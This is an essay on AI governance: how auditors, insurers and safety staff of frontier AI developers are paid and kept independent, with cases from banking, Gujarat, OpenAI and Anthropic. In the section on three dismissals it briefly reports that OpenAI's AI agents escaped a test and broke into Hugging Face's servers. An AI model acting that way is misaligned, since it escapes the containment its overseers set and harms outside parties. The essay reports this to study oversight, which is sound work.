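Verifiers would have little else to lose. The bill protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A verifier that followed the rules can't be guilty of such misconduct. One argument for this protection is that few organisations would take the work without it, because a single lawsuit could bankrupt a small verifier while covering only a fraction of the damage. But the protection could also let a careless verifier keep its fees after a disaster.

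Congress could address the gap on dismissal at little expense by copying a rule for accountants. When a listed US company changes its auditor, it must publicly disclose the change within days, along with any recent disagreements with the old auditor. A similar rule for AI verifiers would make it harder for a developer to hide that it had replaced a strict one, though it wouldn't prevent the replacement.

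OpenAI has endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company might support rules for itself because it believes in them, finds them acceptable, or prefers them to the rules they would replace. The bill would stop states from imposing their own audit rules on developers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets. If Congress passes the bill before 2028, the Illinois audits may never start, although the federal compliance audit would be nearly the same.

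It is uncertain whether Congress will pass the bill. Members of both parties introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### Making an insurer bear the loss

The same AI Frontiers essay, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, argues that developers shouldn't choose and pay their verifiers. It proposes a law requiring developers to buy liability insurance, which pays for harm they cause to others. An insurer has to judge the risk before setting a price, so it would have its own reason to inspect the developer or hire someone to do it.

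Suppose an insurer covers up to $1 billion of damage. Its auditor puts the chance of a disaster that large at 0.5 per cent a year, but the true chance is 2 per cent. The insurer sets its premium to cover an expected $5 million a year in payouts, but the true average is $20 million, so trusting a lenient auditor loses it about $15 million a year on average. The developer would welcome the low estimate because it makes the premium cheaper, but the auditor works for the insurer.

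Insurance can also correct for developers spending too little on safety when the benefits are shared across the industry. The Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, so its owner gains only part of the benefit and may spend too little on safety. A company that insures the whole street gains much more of the benefit. Similarly, an insurer that covers most frontier developers would want each of them to share discoveries that make all their models safer.

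The largest weakness of relying on insurers is that an AI catastrophe could cost far more than any policy covers. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, the policy covers only $1 billion, and a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The safeguard would save society an average of $1 billion a year, but it would save the insurer only $10 million. If the safeguard cost $50 million a year, the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

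*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers of cover for such losses: private insurance, then an industry pool, then federal reinsurance. US nuclear power already has the first two. Each large plant carries about $500 million of private liability insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, the industry must contribute to a shared fund of roughly $16 billion. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return but use their money to cover losses if a specified disaster happens.

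These layers help pay victims, but they don't all make oversight stricter. If the government bears the worst losses, the private insurer has less reason to prevent them. A shared pool may do better, because each developer would have to pay for its rivals' disasters and so would want those rivals inspected. Bond investors also have money at stake, but they would need access to the developer's secrets, or a trustworthy evaluator, to know what they were buying.

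Insurers also have few past AI disasters to base prices on. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers often can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers could price the risk but couldn't check how well customers controlled it.

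Frontier developers should be easier to inspect than thousands of businesses that use AI, because there are only a few of them and an insurer could demand access as a condition of cover. But even with access, an insurer couldn't tell whether the yearly chance of a disaster was 2 per cent or 0.02 per cent. It would have to rely on experts, whose judgement could still be biased, though their client would now be the insurer, which wants an accurate answer.

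Competition can weaken even that motive. If developers can choose their insurer, an insurer that requires expensive safeguards may lose business to one that doesn't. The lenient insurer will eventually pay for its mistakes, but a policy with a 2 per cent chance of a claim each year has an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without one. Its managers may collect bonuses throughout that time and retire before any claim arrives.

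A mandate could reduce this problem by requiring developers to buy cover from a specialised insurer or from a mutual owned jointly by the developers. It could also ban captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because a captive would put the developer back in charge of its own inspection. A mutual wouldn't have to compete for customers, but its owners might all prefer standards that are cheap to meet, so the government would still need to set a minimum standard.

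Instead of starting with a mandate, governments could also require the frontier developers they buy from to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. Brundage told Fortune that large business customers might demand audits too (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026).

Some supporters of these proposals stand to gain from them. An employee of the AI Underwriting Company wrote the research paper *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), though the company did not fund it. The company and Fathom fund Brundage's institute. These ties don't make the arguments wrong, but lawmakers should hear from people who won't sell insurance policies or audits.

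### A pooled levy and assigned auditors

Gujarat's combination of central payment and random assignment has the best experimental support, but none of the laws and bills above uses it. For frontier AI, a public body could charge every large developer a compulsory fee, keep a list of qualified auditors, randomly assign one to each developer and pay the auditor a fixed price.

The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of a federal register, and fine them $10,000 a day for paying late. Congress could extend the fee to cover audits. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects US accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That body could also run the draw.

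Developers could reasonably complain about security, because they would have to show their most valuable secrets to people they didn't choose. An assigned auditor might have worked for a rival or have weak computer security. The public body could let a developer object to an auditor for a specific reason, such as a conflict of interest, and then draw another.

Letting the developer object without giving a reason would be more dangerous. Suppose two of the eight auditors on the list are lenient. A random draw gives the developer a lenient auditor 25 per cent of the time. If the developer could first remove three strict auditors without explanation, its chance would rise to 40 per cent. Auditors would also learn that strict ones get removed from the list, so some would become more lenient.

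There may also be too few auditors for random selection to work. The four organisations in OpenAI's pilot, for example, have different specialities and couldn't easily replace one another. The public body could assign a lead auditor at random and let it hire specialists, much as the FRONTIER Act lets verifiers subcontract. Guaranteed funding might also attract new auditors, since they could earn an income without first persuading a developer to hire them.

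Nobody has tried this with AI developers, and Gujarat's auditors had an easier job because they measured pollution in smoke and water against fixed limits. But auditors in both fields face much the same pressure to please whoever awards the next contract.

### Evaluation by government staff

A government can also employ the evaluators itself. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft that came before the FRONTIER Act, would have had the government's testing centre evaluate American and foreign AI systems and analyse the verifiers' reports. According to Transformer, the draft would have given the centre $100 million a year, ten times its current budget. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission evaluate a powerful model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

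Government evaluators don't depend on developers for business, and they may have classified information about weapons that private auditors can't see. But they need the developer's cooperation unless the law compels it, and much of the centre's work under the discussion draft would have relied on public or voluntary information. Evaluators may also face pressure from ministers, and those who hope to work for a developer later have a conflict of interest.

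The most common objection is that governments can't hire enough experts because they can't match developers' pay. Britain's testing institute has shown that a government can recruit capable people by offering them money and interesting work, but even a larger staff would struggle to examine every developer continuously.

Officials could instead repeat a fifth of the private auditors' tests, without telling the auditors in advance which ones. That would take far fewer people than doing every audit. Honest teams can get different results from the same model, so if the results don't match, officials should first compare the two teams' records and penalize the auditor only if it can't explain the difference.

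## How should overseers be paid, and what should bad news cost them?

No matter who appoints the outside auditors, employees of the company that built a model will usually be the first to see its dangers, and the company usually pays them partly in shares.

Suppose a safety lead holds $10 million of her employer's shares. Releasing a new model would raise their value by 3 per cent, or $300,000, but with probability *q* the release causes a disaster that makes them worthless. On average she gains from the release if

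(1 − *q*) × $10.3 million > $10 million

This is true whenever *q* is below about 3 per cent, however great the harm to others. Suppose the chance of disaster is 2 per cent and the damage to others would be $100 billion. The release then costs the public an average of $2 billion, while she can expect to gain about $94,000. A disaster ten times worse would cost her no more, because her shares can't fall below zero.

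Owning fewer shares would make her gain smaller, but the break-even risk would stay at 3 per cent. If holding the model back would cut the share price by 10 per cent, because a rival would take the customers, the break-even risk rises to about 13 per cent, and she does better to release at any risk below that. If she can sell her shares before anyone discovers the danger, she may lose nothing.

Her shares do give her a reason to stop a release that has a 20 per cent chance of ruining the company. She may also be more careful than someone who goes only by these averages, since losing $10 million would probably hurt her much more than an extra $300,000 would please her. But the risks that worry the public most are often small chances of enormous harm, and in those cases her shares give her a reason to approve the release.

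### Making leniency too expensive

Police officers and inspectors present a similar problem because they can profit by letting offenders go. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed two remedies. An employer can monitor enforcers and pay them well enough that they don't want to risk the job, or enforcers can earn a share of what the offender has to pay.

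The first remedy depends on a simple comparison. Let *G* be what an overseer gains by being lenient, *p* the chance that someone catches her, and *S* what she loses if caught. If she cares only about money, she stays honest when

*pS* ≥ *G*

The safety lead would gain $300,000 from an undeserved release. If the chance of catching her is 10 per cent, she must stand to lose at least $3 million to be deterred. That is more than seven years' pay at $405,000, the top of the base salary range Anthropic has advertised for staff software engineers, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). Doubling the chance of catching her would halve the $3 million, and may be cheaper.

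An employer can give an overseer something to lose by paying her more than she could earn elsewhere. If the job pays $200,000 a year more than her next best offer, and she expects to keep it for another 15 years, dismissal would cost her $3 million. But an overseer who is about to retire or change jobs has little left to lose, and a rival employer might ignore why an overseer was dismissed and hire her right away.

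Deferred pay solves part of this problem. The employer could hold back $600,000 a year and pay each sum five years later. She would have $3 million at risk after five years, but only $600,000 in her first year. Becker and Stigler's solution was for enforcers to post a bond when they start, earn income on it while they work, and get it back as a pension if they have behaved. Few safety researchers could post $3 million, though a developer could put up the money for them.

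Clawback also puts at risk money the overseer has already received. Recovering that money can require suing someone who has paid tax on it and spent the rest, so employers prefer to cancel pay they still hold.

An overseer's deferred pay should be in cash or government bonds. Deferred shares in the developer would give her something to lose from misconduct, but they would also restore her financial interest in the launch.

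### When a lapse is hard to prove

If the chance of catching a lenient overseer is only 1 per cent, the required stake rises from $3 million to $30 million. Honest mistakes create a further difficulty, because an investigator may take bad luck for misconduct. Let *e* be the chance that an honest overseer loses her stake by mistake. She now stays honest when

(*p* − *e*)*S* ≥ *G*

With *p* at 10 per cent and *e* at 5 per cent, the stake has to be $6 million. An honest overseer then loses an average of $300,000 to mistaken penalties, so she will either want higher pay or decline the job. If investigators punish honest and dishonest overseers equally often, no stake of any size will work.

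Suppose the safety lead clears an AI model and it later helps someone attack a power grid. Even if her evidence was reasonable at the time, investigators who know the outcome will find it hard to judge her fairly. A clawback that depended on the outcome would also teach overseers to object to everything. It would be fairer to penalise acts that leave a record, such as deleting results or signing for a test that nobody ran.

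Experience with company accounts suggests that even a good clawback has a limited effect. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2012) found that companies had to correct their accounts less often after adopting clawback for executives. In 2015, they found that these companies relied more on other ways to raise reported profits, such as cutting research spending, which is legal and doesn't make the accounts false. An AI overseer who feared clawback for hiding a result might likewise choose a gentler test, and nobody could prove that she chose it for the wrong reason.

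Companies listed in the United States must already be able to claw back executive pay that was based on financial results, but only when they have to correct their accounts. The rule wouldn't apply to a listed developer that published a misleading safety report but didn't misstate its accounts.

None of this does much about biased judgement, although a large penalty might make an honest overseer keep better records, which a colleague could use to find her mistakes.

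### How banks pay their risk staff

Banks have long employed people to restrain colleagues who make money by taking risks. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators concluded that pay had encouraged traders to take large risks and collect their bonuses before the losses appeared. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, set the principle that pay for the staff who control those risks should be independent of the business they check and high enough to reflect the importance of the job. European guidelines add that this pay should be mostly fixed.

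For example, if a bank's trading desk has a record year, the risk manager who sets its limits shouldn't get a bigger bonus for it. The desk's boss shouldn't decide her bonus either, as the scandal at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, showed. The senior risk officer for its retail bank reported mainly to the head of that business, who set its sales targets. Under pressure to meet those targets, staff opened up to 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. After the scandal became public in 2016, the board cancelled or took back about $69 million of the chief executive's pay and $67 million of the retail head's.

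Britain has some of the strictest rules on bankers' pay. Since 2015 banks have had to be able to claw back bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them, and for up to ten years for senior managers under investigation. In October 2025 regulators loosened the rules on deferring bonuses. They cut the minimum deferral period to four years, from seven for senior managers and five for others whose work can put the bank at risk, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Senior managers can also receive the first instalment after one year instead of three, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025). The regulator had proposed a five-year deferral period for some senior managers, according to the Bank of England's *PS21/25* (2025), but shortened it further after hearing from the industry.

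Banks with powerful risk managers did better in the 2008 financial crisis. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored the risk departments of large US banking groups. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was one of its five best-paid executives or earned more relative to the chief executive, or if the board's risk committee was more active. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009) found that mortgages defaulted less often when the lender's risk manager earned a larger share of top executives' pay. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board instead of to the chief executive.

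Cautious banks may give their risk managers more power, so these studies can't show how much difference the risk managers themselves made. The studies support giving overseers high pay, seniority and access to the board. They don't settle the argument about equity, because they measure how much risk managers earn compared with other executives, not whether cash works better than shares.

High rank didn't protect every risk manager who brought bad news. Paul Moore, the head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, lost his job in 2004 after he warned that its sales culture had become dangerous. HBOS said the dismissal had nothing to do with his warnings. KPMG, the bank's auditor, investigated at HBOS's request and reached the same conclusion. HBOS needed a rescue in 2008, which doesn't prove why it dismissed Moore, but colleagues who saw him leave may have concluded that his warnings were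 the reason.

### Should safety staff own shares?

In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024), Adam Scholl argued that AI companies should pay the people who judge whether models are safe in cash rather than equity. He wrote that nearly everyone whose job is to sound the alarm could lose a huge sum by doing so.

The cost of paying evaluators in cash instead of equity looks manageable. One reply to Scholl's post estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at large AI companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks, and at that rate, replacing the equity of 100 evaluators would take about $60 million a year. Pay has probably risen since 2024, but even several times that amount would be small for a company the size of Anthropic.

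Other replies raised better objections. If evaluators own as much equity as their colleagues, a warning may be more convincing because it costs them money, and colleagues may accept bad news more readily from someone who is losing money too. Scholl answered that a company should act on the size of the risk, whatever the warning costs the person who gives it. The commenter who raised the objection agreed that companies should work that way but doubted that they did, and still favoured cash.

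The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy to help write the principles that guide Anthropic's AI model Claude, and explained his decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future at 10 per cent or more, and acknowledged that equity in the company could make him less willing to push for choices that would hurt it. Scholl asked him why he felt comfortable accepting the equity.

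Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real but the money was too much to turn down casually. He could donate it, help his family, pay for his own projects, or use it to stay free to leave. He also said that salaries create conflicts too, since someone who needs next month's pay may avoid annoying the boss. He decided to accept the equity for now and reconsider as he learned more about the job.

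He also saw a danger in asking safety staff to give up equity without replacing it. Equity is a large part of total pay, so safety work would pay much less than work on making models more capable, and researchers who cared about both safety and money would have a reason to choose capabilities work. Cash therefore has to match the value of the equity, which is hard because the share price can change. If the shares triple after the company sets the two packages, the evaluators will end up far behind their colleagues. The company could instead put the evaluators' money into a broad fund that excludes AI companies, where it could grow without depending on the next launch.

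Supporters of equity argue that it attracts talented people and ties them to the company's long-term success. Staff usually receive their shares over several years, so they gain little from a launch that makes money at first but leads to lawsuits a year later. This argument is reasonable for engineers but weaker for evaluators, because the company can prosper even after imposing a risk on everyone else.

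An Anthropic employee commenting on Carlsmith's post said equity barely affected his decisions. He had argued internally for things that would cost Anthropic money and didn't recall ever thinking about his shares. He believed his friends, colleagues and stable, high-status job biased him far more. Another commenter objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The company-valuation experiments support this objection, because the advisers greatly underestimated how much their role had swayed them.

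But those experiments also support the employee's point about other sources of bias, because advisers on a flat fee still favoured their client. Some evidence from real companies points against equity. Archambeault, DeZoort and Hermanson (2008) found that companies that gave stock options to the directors who oversee the audit were more likely to have to correct their accounts later. The link may not be causal, because fast-growing companies tend to give more options and may also make more accounting mistakes.

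Selling shares may achieve little when other ties remain. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president. He argued in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that getting rid of her equity would hardly change his conflict of interest, because he couldn't claim to be impartial about his wife's company. He is probably right about his own case, but most evaluators aren't married to an executive, so for them shares may be the largest interest that an employer can easily remove.

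### Anthropic's listing and its donation pledges

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the shares began trading the next day, closed at $97.17, and fell 8.5 per cent the day after. A safety lead who held $10 million of them at the first day's close would have lost $850,000 the next day, almost three times what she stood to gain from the release in the earlier example. She can't control most price movements, but she might be able to prevent a fall by delaying bad news.

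*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that many of the company's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring. The lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the founders, and it can end earlier after the company reports certain results. The weeks before it ends are an awkward time to report a danger, because a fall in the share price would hit staff just before their first chance to sell. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by having an outside manager sell evaluators' shares on dates fixed months ahead.

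About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme that gives shares to charity, and Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock. That would average almost $9 million per participant, although early employees probably account for much of it. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one share for each one that newer employees pledge. The employee who commented under Carlsmith's post said the larger match applies to at most half of a person's equity.

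The pledges make staff less likely to act from greed, but staff still benefit from a high share price. Suppose the safety lead pledges half of her $10 million and gets the larger match. She keeps $5 million, and charities stand to receive $20 million. A 3 per cent rise in the share price is now worth $750,000 to her and the causes she cares about, instead of $300,000. The break-even risk is still about 3 per cent. She may also find it easier to justify a release if she expects the money to save lives than if she plans to spend it on herself.

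The same employee argued that without his own shares he would still have 99 per cent as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed, because colleagues had pledged far larger sums to the causes he would support. If so, paying one evaluator in cash instead of shares would barely weaken that motive, but it would remove her personal gain and make her easier for outsiders to trust.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company's stock-market filing, *Form S-1* (2026), calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The trustees who help choose Anthropic's directors are supposed to have no financial stake, according to the filing, but the company applies no such rule to its safety staff in general.

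Anthropic seems to worry about how the money will affect its staff. It reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the shares fell to zero. One candidate admitted he wouldn't be happy, according to Fore. The question is a poor test, though it may start a useful conversation. Candidates give up nothing by saying they would accept the loss, and some spend more than $4,000 on interview coaching.

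### Leaving OpenAI

Money that a company hasn't yet paid, or can take back, gives it power over what staff say as well as what they do. In May 2024 the news site *Vox* reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. If they refused, they could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign. He said he expected to lose equity that made up at least 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI released most former employees from their promises within days and said it would not cancel their equity.

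Becker and Stigler wanted an overseer to lose money for hiding an offence, whereas former OpenAI staff stood to lose it for describing one. The threat could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out, because nobody who signed the non-disparagement agreements could know that it wouldn't. A developer that defers pay to keep its overseers honest should therefore let somebody else hold the money and decide who forfeits it. Carlsmith notes that Anthropic also used to have secret non-disparagement agreements, which it has stopped using and no longer enforces.

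In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's contracts discouraged staff from reporting to regulators and made them give up any government reward for doing so. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

### Three dismissals

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, along with Jasmine Wang, who managed programmes on the safety team. Both researchers had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

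OpenAI said the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't disclose the details.

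The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they leaked a story to the press about a model that was harder to monitor, and they say that they kept to the company's norms at the time. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still working out its policies for an investigation without precedent.
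- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove it, that IT failed to do so, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. He says that he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

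NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the former employees' allegation that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them, and the company's denial. Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss safety staff who mishandle secrets, or people could use the job as cover for leaking. It may also have good reasons not to discuss employees in public. But the same silence could hide the removal of staff the company found inconvenient.

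Other employees may become more cautious either way. Suppose a researcher has $10 million in unvested shares and thinks a frank talk with an outside evaluator carries a 2 per cent chance of dismissal. The talk then costs her $200,000 on average, which she can avoid by postponing it. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside organisations. Written rules would reduce this fear at almost no cost and make real violations easier to prove.

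They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR. That hasn't happened. METR is one of the four evaluators in the pilot OpenAI announced in November.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some of the people who assess or manage catastrophic risks at frontier developers. A developer can't punish them for reporting a danger if they have reasonable cause to believe it is specific and substantial. The danger must involve a catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it how they are responding to the report.

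If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to present clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This helps when the two sides give different reasons for the dismissal, and a company that had given no public explanation would have to give one in court.

The law covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and certain colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR. An employee who tells METR about a danger that a manager has ignored may therefore have less protection than one who tells the attorney general, even though METR is more likely to understand the problem. Many of the people who test models are contractors, and the law generally doesn't protect them. It also may not cover warnings about smaller dangers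 or disagreements about how to interpret test results.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

Protection only limits a whistleblower's losses, but since 2010 US law has also offered a reward, similar to Becker and Stigler's second remedy of paying enforcers a share of the penalty. Someone whose original information leads the SEC to impose more than $1 million in penalties for breaking securities law can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. On a $50 million penalty, that would be $5 million to $15 million, enough to compensate the safety lead for losing much or all of her equity. By late 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2 billion, including $279 million to one person.

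Older evidence suggests that such rewards prompt people to disclose information. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 14 per cent of the cases outside health care but 41 per cent of those in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered. Health care may differ in other ways, but Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found a similar effect when US court decisions made rewards for reporting fraud against the government more attractive. Whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, and a larger share ended in settlements, which suggests that most of the extra cases weren't worthless.

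The threat of a report may also prevent fraud. Some US companies already faced state laws that rewarded whistleblowers before the SEC began its own reward programme. Berger and Lee (2022) found that accounting fraud then fell more at companies that had not faced such laws.

The rewards have to be large because reporting puts an employee's career at serious risk. In the cases Dyck and colleagues studied, 82 per cent of the employees who gave their names said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

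The SEC programme fits AI safety poorly. A developer that released a dangerous model might not break securities law if it told investors the truth about the model. The reward is also a share of a penalty, so an employee whose warning prevents a disaster may earn nothing. Lawmakers could create a separate fund to pay for warnings that independent experts later confirm. One reply to Scholl's post suggested paying evaluators nothing until they proved a danger, then giving them a huge prize. Another pointed out that this would exclude good evaluators who have no other income.

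### False reports and moral motives

Rewards also attract bad information. In the year to September 2024 the SEC received about 25,000 tips, and more than 14,000 of them came from two people. A safety office with a dozen staff would struggle with far fewer. Overseers could also use the prospect of a reward to extort developers, by threatening to make a false report unless they are paid.

Protecting whistleblowers can cause a similar problem. In an experiment by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), some participants played employees who might report fraud, and others played prosecutors. When employees could get protection by claiming to believe that fraud had occurred, they made more true reports and more false ones. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate, which weakened the deterrent. Requiring some factual support for a claim reduced the problem. But an AI overseer may have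 to act on weak evidence, because proof might not arrive until after the AI is released. A developer could accept internal reports based on weak evidence but require stronger evidence before paying a reward.

Paying overseers only for raising alarms would tempt them to exaggerate. The Gujarat reform instead paid pollution auditors for accuracy, and needed surprise re-checks to measure it. A developer could also pay overseers for accuracy when another team can repeat their tests, such as measuring how often a model succeeds in a simulated break-in. But the developer can't grade an estimate that a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, because one release will almost never reveal whether the estimate was right.

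Money can also weaken the wish to do the right thing. For *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini sent pairs of Israeli high-school students door to door to collect for charity. Unpaid pairs raised about 239 shekels on average. Pairs offered a payment equal to 1 per cent of what they raised collected 154, and those offered 10 per cent collected 219. Students offered a small payment seem to have treated the collecting as a badly paid job rather than a good deed.

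Whistleblowing sometimes shows the same pattern. In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) asked more than 2,000 US employees how they would respond to imagined cases of illegal conduct at work under different laws, and found that a reward could make people less willing to report it. But in a laboratory experiment with real money, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) found that rewards made people substantially more likely to report a fraud and did little to crowd out their other motives.

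Many AI safety staff took the job because they fear a catastrophe, so a bonus of a few thousand dollars for each problem they report might insult them and change nothing. A large award makes more sense for someone who would lose a career and a fortune by speaking out. The developer could describe it as compensation for those losses and let the whistleblower give it to charity.

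## Can directors with no financial stake hold a company back?

If owning shares makes employees reluctant to stop a launch, a developer could leave the decision to directors who own none. In November 2023, a six-person nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and three of its members were outsiders without equity. Those three helped remove the chief executive, and within a week two of them had given up their seats.

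### Four days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 the three outsiders (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner) and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, dismissed Sam Altman. They told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the directors resigned. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and D'Angelo was the only director who had voted to remove him and stayed on the board.

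The staff had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. The crisis put the sale in doubt. Some employees may have signed to protect it, but many admired Altman, many were angry that nobody would explain the decision, and the last few hundred may have signed because everyone else had. Whatever the employees' reasons, the directors' lack of equity didn't help the board much when it needed the cooperation of people who held a lot of equity.

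The staff's threat to leave also worked on directors who cared only about safety. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have built the same technology at a company that no nonprofit controlled.

The directors' motives are still in dispute. Toner said in a 2024 interview that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, had not told it that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had not warned it before releasing ChatGPT. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of the memo's evidence came from one other executive.

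Some investors blamed effective altruism. Toner and McCauley had ties to the movement, and many people in it worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Others pointed out that D'Angelo ran Quora, whose chatbot service competed with products OpenAI had just launched. No evidence has emerged that this affected his vote, and Altman's side accepted him on the new board, but his role at Quora shows that a director without shares can still have a commercial interest.

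The new board hired a law firm to investigate. The firm found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products, had led to Altman's dismissal. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers but that his conduct had not required them to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. The finding about trust doesn't necessarily conflict with Toner's account, because a director who can't believe what she hears about safety processes can't oversee them, even if no particular product worries her.

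The crisis was a poor test of whether a board can stop a dangerous model, because the directors dismissed a popular chief executive without notice or giving evidence. A board that held back one release and published the test results might get more support from staff. Toner and McCauley, two of those directors, were more pessimistic. They wrote in 2024 that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

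### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In September 2024 OpenAI gave an independent committee of directors the power to delay launches, according to Fortune (2024). The committee replaced the original Safety and Security Committee, which could only make recommendations and included Altman. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair of the new committee. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

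The committee's powers became harder to remove in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove every director of the business. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. California's attorney general said he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

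OpenAI signed a memorandum with him that sets out the main terms. The committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Fortune (2025) reported that safety decisions must come before financial considerations. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, but he can attend every meeting of the commercial board. He said the agreement largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But OpenAI would now find it harder to take those powers back quietly, because a state official can hold the company to them.

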